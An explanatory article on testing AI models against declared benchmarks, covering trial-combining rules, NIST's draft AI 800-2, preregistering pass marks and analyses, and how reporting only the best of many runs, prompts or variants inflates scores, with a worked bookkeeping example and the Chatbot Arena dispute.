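# Validating AI models against declared benchmarks: how often to test and what pass counts mean

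## What it means to test a model against a declared benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Developers, governments and researchers use benchmarks to measure AI models, most often language models, which take in text and produce text. A benchmark is declared when a developer commits to its version, the test procedure and the score the model must reach before anyone has seen a result. The developer then runs the test and reports a pass count, which is the number of items the model passed out of those it attempted. If the developer declares several benchmarks, the pass count may instead be the number of benchmarks the model passed.

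Suppose a developer of bookkeeping software declares a benchmark of 200 problems, each with one correct figure as its answer, and a pass mark of 90%, or 180 correct answers. The model tries each problem once and gets 184 right (92%), so the developer announces that the model has passed and releases it. What a customer or regulator may conclude from the announcement depends on how the test worked, from the problems to the final decision.

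### The parts of a test

An item is one question or task, here one bookkeeping problem. The evaluator puts it in a prompt with instructions and a format for the answer, and may give the model tools such as a calculator or a web browser. A model that uses tools in a loop and works out its own next steps is an agent, and the software that manages those steps is its scaffold.

Each attempt at an item is a trial. One trial may tell evaluators little, because language models generate text partly at random and can solve a problem once and miss it the next time. Evaluators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out in *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. One cause is how a provider's computers group requests.

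A scorer then marks each output. For the bookkeeping problems, a short program can compare the model's figure with the answer key. Open-ended answers need a human grader or a second language model that grades against written criteria. The Network advises evaluators to check a sample of the second model's grades against human judgments.

The evaluator then calculates the aggregate score. With one trial per item, it is 184 divided by 200. With several trials per item, the evaluator must choose a rule for combining them, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a weaker model has a 70% chance of solving each of the 200 items on any one trial, and the evaluator runs three independent trials per item.

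| Rule for combining three trials | Expected score | Against a 90% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all trials | 70.0% | Fails |
| Item passes if at least two trials succeed | 78.4% | Fails |
| Item passes if at least one trial succeeds ("pass@3") | 97.3% | Passes |
| Item passes only if all three succeed | 34.3% | Fails |

The model and its answers are the same in every row. Pass@3 shows whether the model can find the answer in three attempts, which may be what a researcher wants to know. A bookkeeper who will ask each question once should look at the average.

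The last two parts are the pass mark and the decision. The pass mark is the score the model must reach. Based on the result, the developer decides whether to release the model, hold it back, or release it with restrictions. Technical guidance does not always cover these parts. The Network's document, for example, leaves out the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows every step will have a sound score but still need a reason to set the pass mark at 90% rather than 85% or 99%.

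### NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2

On January 30, 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on tests of this kind, numbered AI 800-2 and titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is voluntary, and its main audience is technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems. The notice that opened it for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, sets out three stages:

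1. Define the objectives of the evaluation and select benchmarks that meet them.
2. Implement and run the evaluation. This stage includes designing the procedure, tracking results and finding bugs.
3. Analyze and report the results. Here evaluators estimate uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants evaluators to begin by writing down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. Setting a pass mark is part of deciding how to use the results, so it belongs most naturally in this first stage. Smith also reports that NIST thinks automated benchmarks work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay stable over time. Bookkeeping problems with one right figure fit that description, but advice to a client whose business is failing does not.

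Researchers at Princeton University welcomed the structure but thought the draft put too much emphasis on accuracy. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they argue that reliability should be an objective in its own right, and that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to work alone. This matters for the bookkeeping developer, who set a pass mark of 90% and didn't say in the announcement whether anyone will check the figures.

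The comment period closed on March 31, 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December, and the Network's later guidance still links to the initial draft. NIST has meanwhile moved on to related subjects, and on November 24 it opened comments on a separate draft, SP 2400-801, with the notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using an AI system, which a benchmark of the model alone does not measure.

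### A model version under a protocol

A test's protocol is its full procedure: the items, prompts, tools, number of trials, computing budget and scoring. A score belongs to a particular version of a model under a particular protocol. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the thing under test in the same two parts. Its identity consists of fixed attributes such as the name, the version and whether the base model has been trained further. Its operational context covers how the evaluator accesses the model, the settings, the tools and the budget.

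The same model can score differently when any of that context changes. More reasoning effort, meaning more work before the model answers, generally raises scores and costs more. A company hosting the model may run a compressed copy or reduce how much text it can take in, and the Network warns that two hosts can offer the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Safeguards that make a model refuse some requests will lower its score on items resembling those requests. Web access may let the model look up the answers.

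Wording can also affect results. The Princeton group tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a connection timing out, but could fail when someone rephrased the request without changing its meaning. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Even so, a score from a single prompt on a single run is weak evidence of how a model will perform when thousands of customers phrase the question their own way.

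Developers and evaluators also change the protocol on purpose to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They rewrite instructions, adjust the format or raise the reasoning effort, and see what helps. The Network tells them to use different items for this than for the final score, and counts failing to do so among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside a handful of items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. A final test of 200 items would then need a pool of roughly 700 to 1,000. If the bookkeeping developer had only the 200 items and kept adjusting its prompt until 184 passed, part of the 92% would reflect the adjusting.

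Two papers may report different scores for the same model name on the same benchmark, and published results often leave out the details a reader would need to explain the difference. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) examined this problem by scoring twelve well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed about their own evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the model. Ghaderi scored the papers alone, in a single pass, and measured only disclosure, so a paper with a low score may still have correct results, although readers cannot repeat a test whose protocol is missing.

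### What the 184 passes leave open

Even with the protocol in hand, the bookkeeping record raises several questions.

- **Who chose the test, and when?** A developer that tried ten benchmarks and then announced the one with the best result would have a much weaker case than one that named its benchmark first.
- **Are the passes real?** The answer key may contain errors, the model may have met the problems in its training data, or it may have found a shortcut. The margin is small: five false passes among the 184 would leave 179, which is below the mark.
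- **How uncertain is 92%?** Another run, or another 200 problems, would probably give a different number.
- **How long does the result stay valid?** The developer may update the model next month, and customers may start to bring problems that the benchmark does not contain.

The uncertainty in the 92% depends on which of two quantities it estimates. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the model solves item *i* on a single trial. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *p*ᵢ over the 200 items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is the average of the same chance over all the bookkeeping problems that the items are meant to represent, nearly all of which are not in the benchmark.

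Two imaginary models show how these differ. One always solves the same 184 problems and always fails the same 16. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 92%, and more runs would give the same result. The other has a 92% chance of solving each problem. Its benchmark accuracy is also 92%, but its pass count varies from run to run, and it would miss the 90% mark in about one run in eight. Repeating the test would distinguish the two models, but it would not show how the first would do on new problems. Its 16 failures might all involve foreign currency, for example, which might be rare in the benchmark and common in customers' accounts.

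NIST formalized the distinction in its statistical publication AI 800-3 in February 2026. In a comparison included in NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the range of uncertainty is wider for generalized accuracy because it reflects the choice of items as well as the randomness of the answers. "The model passed 184 of these 200 problems" is a fact about one run, while "The model gets 92% of bookkeeping problems right" is a claim about generalized accuracy and requires items that resemble a fair sample of bookkeeping problems. The claim also requires construct validity, which is the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure. If the problems reward little besides quick arithmetic, adding more of them will not make the test a better measure of bookkeeping ability.

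### Ranking, checking a claim, ruling out a danger

Ranking models requires a fair comparison but no pass mark. According to the Network, every model should always be scored the same way, but whether to standardize prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Prior exposure to the test items can also distort a comparison. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program, announced in July 2026, will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). The program starts with few datasets and tasks, so NIST cautioned against reading too much into the early results, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

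The bookkeeping developer, by contrast, has made a claim about its own model and offers a test as support. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats this as a distinct purpose called claim validation, in which the evaluator checks whether the system performs as claimed, within its stated limitations. NTIA sees two advantages: the question lends itself to a yes or no answer, and consumer protection law often provides remedies against false claims. The weakness is that the developer writes the claim, and a modest or oddly narrow claim can be true but of little use to the buyer. This is a reason to have evaluations that use criteria independent of the developer's claims.

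In a test for a dangerous ability, the pass mark is a ceiling. The model is acceptable if it scores below the mark, and a score of 92% would be alarming. Chemistry is one area of concern. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry applications, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Tests like this reverse a developer's incentive to draw out the model's best performance. Poor prompts hurt the developer's score on a bookkeeping test, but on a chemistry test they make the model look safer, as does leaving refusals switched on when trying to measure what the model knows. A low score is therefore evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to draw out the dangerous ability.

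Some safety tests measure a model's behavior more than its ability. The AI company Anthropic uses "safety evaluation" for tests of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

### Developer, outside evaluator, auditor

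The developer builds the model, declares the benchmark and often runs the test. The developer also knows the most about the model and has the most to gain if it passes.

An outside evaluator runs its own tests. It may be a company, a research group or a public body such as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now CAISSI). NIST reports that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. An outside evaluator that gets 87% on the bookkeeping problems has not necessarily shown that the developer lied. It may have used a different host or a lower reasoning effort than the developer did, so the first step is to compare the two protocols.

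An auditor examines the developer's record to check whether the declaration came before the results, the run followed the protocol, the logs contain 184 passes, and the developer announced no more than the logs support. This role is based on financial auditing. The accounting firm PwC, in a comment that NTIA cites, proposed that a company's management assert that its AI system complies with a standard and that a third party then provide assurance on the assertion. An auditor may need to rerun some items but does not have to repeat the whole test. It can also find the bookkeeping record fully accurate without judging whether 90% is good enough for anyone's accounts. An organization can evaluate for one developer and audit for another, but if it does both for the same test, it is checking its own work.

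## Declaring the benchmark, the pass mark and the analysis in advance

An auditor can check the bookkeeping developer's 184 passes only if the developer declared, before the run, how it would settle the choices that could change the score. A declaration such as "We will test the model on 200 problems and require 90%" leaves too many of those choices open. Suppose a run produces 178 correct answers, 18 wrong ones and 4 outputs that the scoring program cannot read. If the developer counts the unreadable outputs as failures, the model scores 178 out of 200 (89%) and fails. If the developer leaves them out, the model scores 178 out of 196 (90.8%) and passes. There are arguments for both rules, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the outputs can decide whether the model passes.

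Scientists have long had the same problem with p-hacking, which means analyzing a dataset in different ways until the wanted finding appears. The usual defense is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis, measures and analysis plan before collecting any data. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that this works because the data do not exist yet. That condition is hard to meet with a language model, since anyone with access can run it, look at the output and start again.

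### What a declaration fixes

The developer must first say whether it is claiming a result on these 200 problems or a success rate on bookkeeping problems in general, which would take stronger evidence, because the rest of the declaration depends on that claim. It should also state what it will decide based on the results. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting checklist drawn from 52 papers on AI evaluation, which includes a question about which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as release, redesign or closer monitoring.

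The developer then has to specify the benchmark, the model and the test conditions. Benchmark authors correct and extend their benchmarks, so the declaration needs a version number and, if the developer will run only some of the items, a list of them or the rule for drawing them. It also needs the exact model version, since a product name may cover several updates. The test conditions include the prompts, tools and computing budget. For elicitation, the developer should state how much tuning it will do, on which items, and when it will stop.

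The declaration also gives the number of trials per item and the rule for combining their results. If a second language model grades the answers, the declaration should also give that model's version and prompt.

Rules for exclusions and retries are easy to overlook. In their template for preregistering an experiment, Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to define a valid output and state what happens to an invalid one. In their own study, they reran an invalid output once with the same settings and dropped it if it failed again. That is reasonable when the model is only a tool for labeling data, but too lenient in a product test, because a customer who gets an unreadable answer has no answer. The declaration should also limit retries to technical faults, because a retry after a wrong answer is another trial.

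The last things to declare are the pass mark and the statistical rule that goes with it. A score of 184 passes if the bookkeeping developer requires 180 correct answers, but fails if it requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 90%, because the interval runs from about 87% to 95%. A developer that hadn't declared the rule in advance could truthfully report either result.

Most developers publish less than this even after a test. Reuel and colleagues gathered more than 100,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run.

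### A declaration for the bookkeeping model

The bookkeeping developer could fit its declaration on one page.

| Field | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model will solve at least 180 of the 200 problems in one run. The developer claims nothing about other problems. |
| Decision | If the model fails, the developer will hold it back. If it passes, the developer may release it. The developer will publish the result in either case. |
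| Benchmark | Version 1.2, all 200 items. |
| Model | Build 3.1.0, with no further training, on the developer's own servers. |
| Prompt and tools | The attached prompt for every item, a calculator, no web access. |
| Elicitation | 40 hours of prompt tuning on 600 other problems. The tuning ended before the date of this declaration. |
| Trials | One per item, at temperature zero and medium reasoning effort, with a limit of two minutes. |
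| Scorer | Script 1.4, which accepts a figure that matches the answer key to the cent. |
| Exclusions and retries | No exclusions. Refusals and unreadable answers count as failures. After a server error with no output, the evaluator repeats the trial once. A second error counts as a failure. |
| Pass mark | 180 correct answers (90%). |
| Statistical rule | The count alone decides. The developer will also report a 95% confidence interval. |
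| Deviations | Before the run, the developer will date and publish any amendment. After it, the developer will list every departure, give the reason, and report the score with and without it. |

The last entry is the most likely to matter. Suppose the developer reviews the 16 failures and finds one where the model was right and the answer key was wrong. It then reports 184 as the declared result and 185 as the corrected one, and the model passes either way. With 179 passes, the same correction would turn a fail into a pass. The developer would have to report a fail and argue publicly for the correction. Readers should then ask whether it also looked for errors in the key among the 179 passes, since rechecking only the failures can raise the score but never lower it.

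The declaration also shows the weak points of the test. The claim is modest, and a rule that ignores the confidence interval favors the developer. A customer can object to either before anyone knows the score.

### Showing that the declaration came first

A registry is the simplest way to prove when a developer wrote its declaration. AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework (OSF), two registries that scientists use for preregistration, keep timestamped copies, and Thomas and colleagues fitted their template to the short AsPredicted form. A developer could still register ten declarations in private and show only the one that its model met, but the registries make this harder. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicates, and OSF requires registrations to become public after an embargo.

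Some declarations are too sensitive to publish. A pass mark for a chemical weapons test may reveal what the testers consider dangerous, and publishing the prompts may be more harmful. The developer can deposit the declaration with a third party instead. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) accept this as an alternative to a public statement in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. In their sample wording, a developer shares its criteria with government AI institutes in the UK and the US before it starts testing.

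A developer can commit to a declaration in public while keeping its text secret by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. A function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single digit of the pass mark would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the original one. When the developer releases the declaration, anyone can recompute the string and compare. If the text is short and predictable, a rival could hash a version for every plausible pass mark and see which one matched, so the developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Reuel and colleagues' checklist has a place for hashes of this kind.

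None of these methods shows that the developer had not already run the test. The developer could run the 200 problems in February, see 184 passes, and register a 90% pass mark in March with a genuine timestamp. To rule this out, someone other than the developer has to control either the items or the record of runs.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing whether an AI research agent's result depended on the research it did. The agent's backers register the task, model, tools, budget, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the run. In the full version, an independent authority holds the sealed test and secures the records before anything starts. Every audit the backers start, even one they never finish, uses up part of an error allowance they fixed in advance, so they can't leave unwanted audits out of the count. The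 researchers ran their own audits locally, without the independent authority, and have not yet issued a formal certificate under the procedure.

### Committing before the model exists

Thomas and colleagues found another way to ensure that nobody can try out the analysis on the tested model before registering it. A researcher uses current models to settle the procedure, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model that any company releases afterward.

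The researchers tested the idea on two tasks in which any positive finding would be false. In one, a model judged whether a human or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before large language models were available to the public, so the researchers assumed humans had written them all. In the other, a model read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day in each pair had fewer calories. No one had tried to change what these people ate, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

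A dishonest researcher would want a model whose output shows AI in the reviews, or a drop in calories on the second day. Thomas and colleagues set up 11 configurations that such a researcher might try. Some changed the prompt, for instance by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might have made healthier choices. Others added worked examples, changed the sampling settings or sent the items in batches of ten. The team ran all 11 on 14 earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, registered the plan on March 25, 2026, and then repeated the tests on six models that came out later. When a configuration gave a false finding on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model with valid output.

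| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0% by AI | 50% lower on the second day |
| Threshold for a false finding | 3% | 53% |
| False findings with a later model to check | 23 | 44 |
| Did not recur on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5–87.5% | 58.2–83.7% |

These figures pool the earlier and later models, and the preregistered comparison was much smaller. Seven configurations had produced a false finding on the last model before registration, and six of them did not on xAI's Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model after it. When the team assumed that a researcher would strategically register whichever configuration looked most promising, the method still blocked at least 60% of false findings. It didn't seem to hide real effects either. After the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model detected it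 about as often as a second run of the same model. The median wait was about ten days.

Much of the protection in the diary result may come from having to rerun the analysis after committing to it, rather than from using a new model. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would score at least 53% in about 31% of runs. About 69% of its false findings would therefore disappear on a second attempt, with or without a new model, which is close to the observed 72.7%. Thomas and colleagues stress committing in advance more than using a new model. Four of the six later models still gave a false finding under at least one configuration, so a researcher who merely waited for a newer model and then searched would often have found something. Both tasks also asked for a choice between two labels, and the results may differ for longer answers.

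The study concerns research that uses models as tools for labelling reviews or diaries, whereas the bookkeeping developer is testing the model itself and can't swap in another company's next release. Part of the lesson still applies. Settings that produce a welcome result on one model often fail to do so on the next, so the developer has reason to distrust a 92% result that depends on a prompt tuned for one version. The developer can also copy the order of events by registering the benchmark, protocol and pass mark first, then finishing the model, then running the test once.

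Declaring the benchmark in advance protects a developer's customers less well than it protects the readers of a scientific paper. A researcher has no say in what OpenAI or Google releases next, but a developer trains its own model and could train it specifically for the declared benchmark. The developer would therefore need test items that its own staff have not seen. A developer that builds its software on another company's model is closer to the researcher's position and could follow the method almost unchanged.

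### Existing standards and laws

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, grades how developers report tests for chemical and biological abilities, not the quality of the tests themselves. To meet the minimum on this point, a developer must state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it preregistered that interpretation, in public or with a credible third party. An honest "no" would satisfy the literal wording of the second requirement, so a developer could earn full credit without preregistering.

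The bookkeeping developer could meet the minimum with one sentence saying that 179 or fewer correct answers would be a fail. Judgments about danger usually draw on several kinds of evidence and need a longer rule. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, an imaginary developer moves its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One is a score above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is an improvement of at least 30 percentage points in what novices can do with the model's help. Declaring such a rule in advance keeps the developer from deciding, after seeing the results, that the alarming ones were unimportant.

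Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards combine information about a benchmark, a model and a run in one record. Under their checklist, the people who build an evaluation register its design before building it, and the people who run it register their hypotheses, methods, thresholds and permitted deviations before running it. If they depart from the plan during the run, they record when and why. The cards have no fields for the commitments made before a run, which Reuel and colleagues leave to outside registries, so a completed card doesn't show that an evaluation was preregistered. They feared that fields evaluators couldn't fill from published material would put them off, as had happened with earlier reporting tools.

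European law uses the word "declare" in a looser sense. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants but would not normally include bookkeeping software. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the instructions for use must give the accuracy levels and the metrics. The article doesn't specify a number or a metric. It also doesn't require the provider to choose a pass mark before testing, so a provider that hoped for 90% and measured 87% can declare 87%. The buyer can then hold the provider to that figure, and the article requires systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

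These obligations do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists December 2, 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the obligations to these dates, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late.

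The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that their model has not reached. They also describe how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. This is close to declaring a pass mark for a dangerous ability, except that the developer picks the tiers and may revise them if it records the change and the reason. The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonized standard, which would give developers who follow it a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

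The closest thing to a binding declaration is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer can include when it applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device that uses AI. The plan describes the updates the manufacturer expects to make, their likely benefits and risks, and the procedure for developing and testing them, including the acceptance criteria. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can release an update that follows it and meets the criteria without applying again. An update that misses the criteria can't be released under the plan, and changing the plan generally requires another FDA review. The FDA therefore sees the pass mark before the manufacturer has the result, and the mark stays fixed while the model changes. If bookkeeping software had a similar regulator, a developer could not choose 85% as the pass mark after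 seeing its retrained model score 87%.

### Amendments and exploratory tests

Critics of fixed tests worry that the tests will go out of date. A change in tax rates can make part of the answer key wrong, and customers may start asking about payroll, which the benchmark leaves out. The stakes are higher for tests of dangerous abilities. A test declared in January won't cover a method of attack discovered in March, so a developer that runs only what it declared could record a clean result and miss the threat.

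Developers can amend a declaration if they do so openly. McCaslin and colleagues allow evaluators to change a preregistered interpretation, because new facts may come to light, provided that they acknowledge the change. How much trust an amendment deserves depends mainly on when it is made. Suppose six of the 200 problems use an old tax rate. If the developer drops them a week before the run and sets the pass mark at 175 out of 194, nobody can accuse it of picking the result. If it drops them after the model has scored 184 out of 200, the new score could be anything from 178 to 184 out of 194, depending on how many of the six the model got right, so readers need to see the original score as well. Reuel and colleagues suggest that developers also name in advance the events that will make them reconsider a benchmark, such as contamination or a change to the model. Developers then have a rule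 for when to replace a test, as well as any schedule for repeating it.

Developers can also run as many undeclared tests as they like if they label them as exploratory. In their own study, Thomas and colleagues treated the Grok 4.20 result as confirmatory and the five later models as exploratory follow-ups. The bookkeeping developer might try 50 payroll problems and find that its model solves only 31. The declared result is still 184 out of 200. But the declaration permits the release of a model that passes and doesn't require it, and a payroll score of 62% is a good reason to warn customers or wait.

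Exploratory results should count for more when they go against the developer's interest. A developer has a motive to keep trying tests until one makes its model look good, so an undeclared success is weak evidence, but it has no motive to look for an embarrassing failure and publish it. If one unplanned test shows that a model gives working help with a chemical weapon, the developer should act on it at once, whatever it declared. A reassuring result from an unplanned test should not override a declared test that showed cause for concern.

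## How choosing which results to report raises scores

A developer can mislead its customers with true scores by publishing only the highest of many. The bookkeeping developer could run ten benchmarks and announce only its model's best result. It could test several variants of the model from the end of training and report the one that scored highest. It could try different prompts, tools and amounts of computing on the same 200 problems. Or it could run the same test ten times without changing anything and report the best run. In each case the 184 passes would be real, but customers could not know about the other scores.

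### The best of ten equal scores

Suppose the developer has ten equally good variants, each with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each one once on 200 items. Their scores will differ by luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that luck, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1/200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. With 200 items the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, so the score of variant *k* is about *p* + SE × *Z*ₖ, where *Z*ₖ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since *p* and SE are the same for all the variants, the one with the largest *Z* has the highest score. The expected best score of *N* variants is therefore

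*p* + SE × E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ)], with *n* = *N*.

The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. With a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, the best of the ten will therefore score about 3.3 points too high on average, or 93.3%, although all ten have a true accuracy of 90%.

| Variants tested | Expected maximum of the draws | Average excess (points) | Average best score |
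|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 91.2% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 92.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.3 | 93.3% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.0 | 94.0% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.8 | 94.8% |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few attempts. A longer benchmark reduces it. With 800 items, the standard error and the inflation are both half as large.

Choosing which run to report can raise a model's chance of passing by more than the 3.3 points it adds to the score. A model with a true rate of 88% would reach 180 correct answers in about 23% of single runs, but it would do so at least once in ten independent runs about 92% of the time.

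The calculation assumes that each variant is equally likely to solve each item and that the variants' results are independent. If all ten always solved the same 180 problems, their scores would be identical, and reporting the best one would not raise the result. Real models fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. One agent averaged 23.9%. The formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points for that rate, but the standard deviation between its runs was only 1.4 points, probably because it solved some tasks every time and others never.

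With the measured spread in place of the formula's, the best-of-ten rule does well on their data:

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average of ten runs | Standard deviation | Predicted best | Actual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 26.1% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 65.2% | 65.0% |
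| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 32.9% | 32.4% |

Reporting only the best run can also change a ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents try to make software run faster, reports each agent's scores from three rounds. Grok 4.6 averaged 26.2% and GLM-5.3-Flash 25.6%. If each developer had published only its best round, GLM-5.3-Flash would have led, 29.1% to 27.5%.

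### Prompts, attempts and real differences

Choosing among settings differs from choosing among runs because settings can change how well a model performs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. With another scaffold, it solved 34.4% on the first attempt and 52.9% when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A customer who uses the better temperature, or who makes five attempts and can recognize a correct one, will get some of that benefit.

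Developers often choose a prompt without thinking of it as selection. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They tested six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each dataset. Most models scored higher on a public leaderboard, which used one prompt per task, than their median across the 40 prompts. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others used their defaults. When the others used their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first, although no developer controls its rivals' prompts on a real leaderboard.

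Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development without intending to game the benchmark. Some of the default prompts they examined were unusually bad, so a single prompt can also make a model look worse than it is. All six models were small and the tests were in English, so the effect may differ in size for large language models.

When the variants' true rates differ, the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. If the true rates have a standard deviation of τ and each measured score has a standard error of SE, the real share of the winner's expected lead is τ²/(τ² + SE²). Suppose τ is 2.1 points, the same as the standard error in the bookkeeping test. The best of ten will then score about 4.6 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. On a second test with new problems, the winner's lead would fall,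 on average, to about 2.3 points.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these "battles" into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the battles between them, leaving ties aside.

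In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and did not have to publish the scores. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider that ran the 27 tests then made one model public, in second place.

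Singh and colleagues proved that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, as in the bookkeeping calculation, and simulated the effect on Arena. They report its size inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. They also tested the effect on the live site, where two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made both models and competes on the leaderboard.

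LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that private testing raised scores by about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrank toward zero as new votes came in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation failed to distinguish picking a variant that got lucky from finding one that is truly better, which it considers part of a benchmark's job.

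The best-of-*N* rule explains most of the gap between the two sides' numbers. The expected maximum of 50 variants is 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. The scores of Cohere's identical copies were less certain, with intervals of about 21 points each way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 such copies would gain about 20 points by chance. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, most of which would have to come from real differences between the variants.

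LMArena is therefore right that luck alone is unlikely to produce gains of 50 or 100 points. Its point about overlapping intervals is weaker, because a provider can exploit chance gaps by testing more copies. Fresh votes reduce the gain from luck, but 3,000 fresh votes only halve it if the operator adds them to 3,000 old ones. A real advantage can also be narrow, since the variant that Arena's voters like best may be no better at a task such as bookkeeping.

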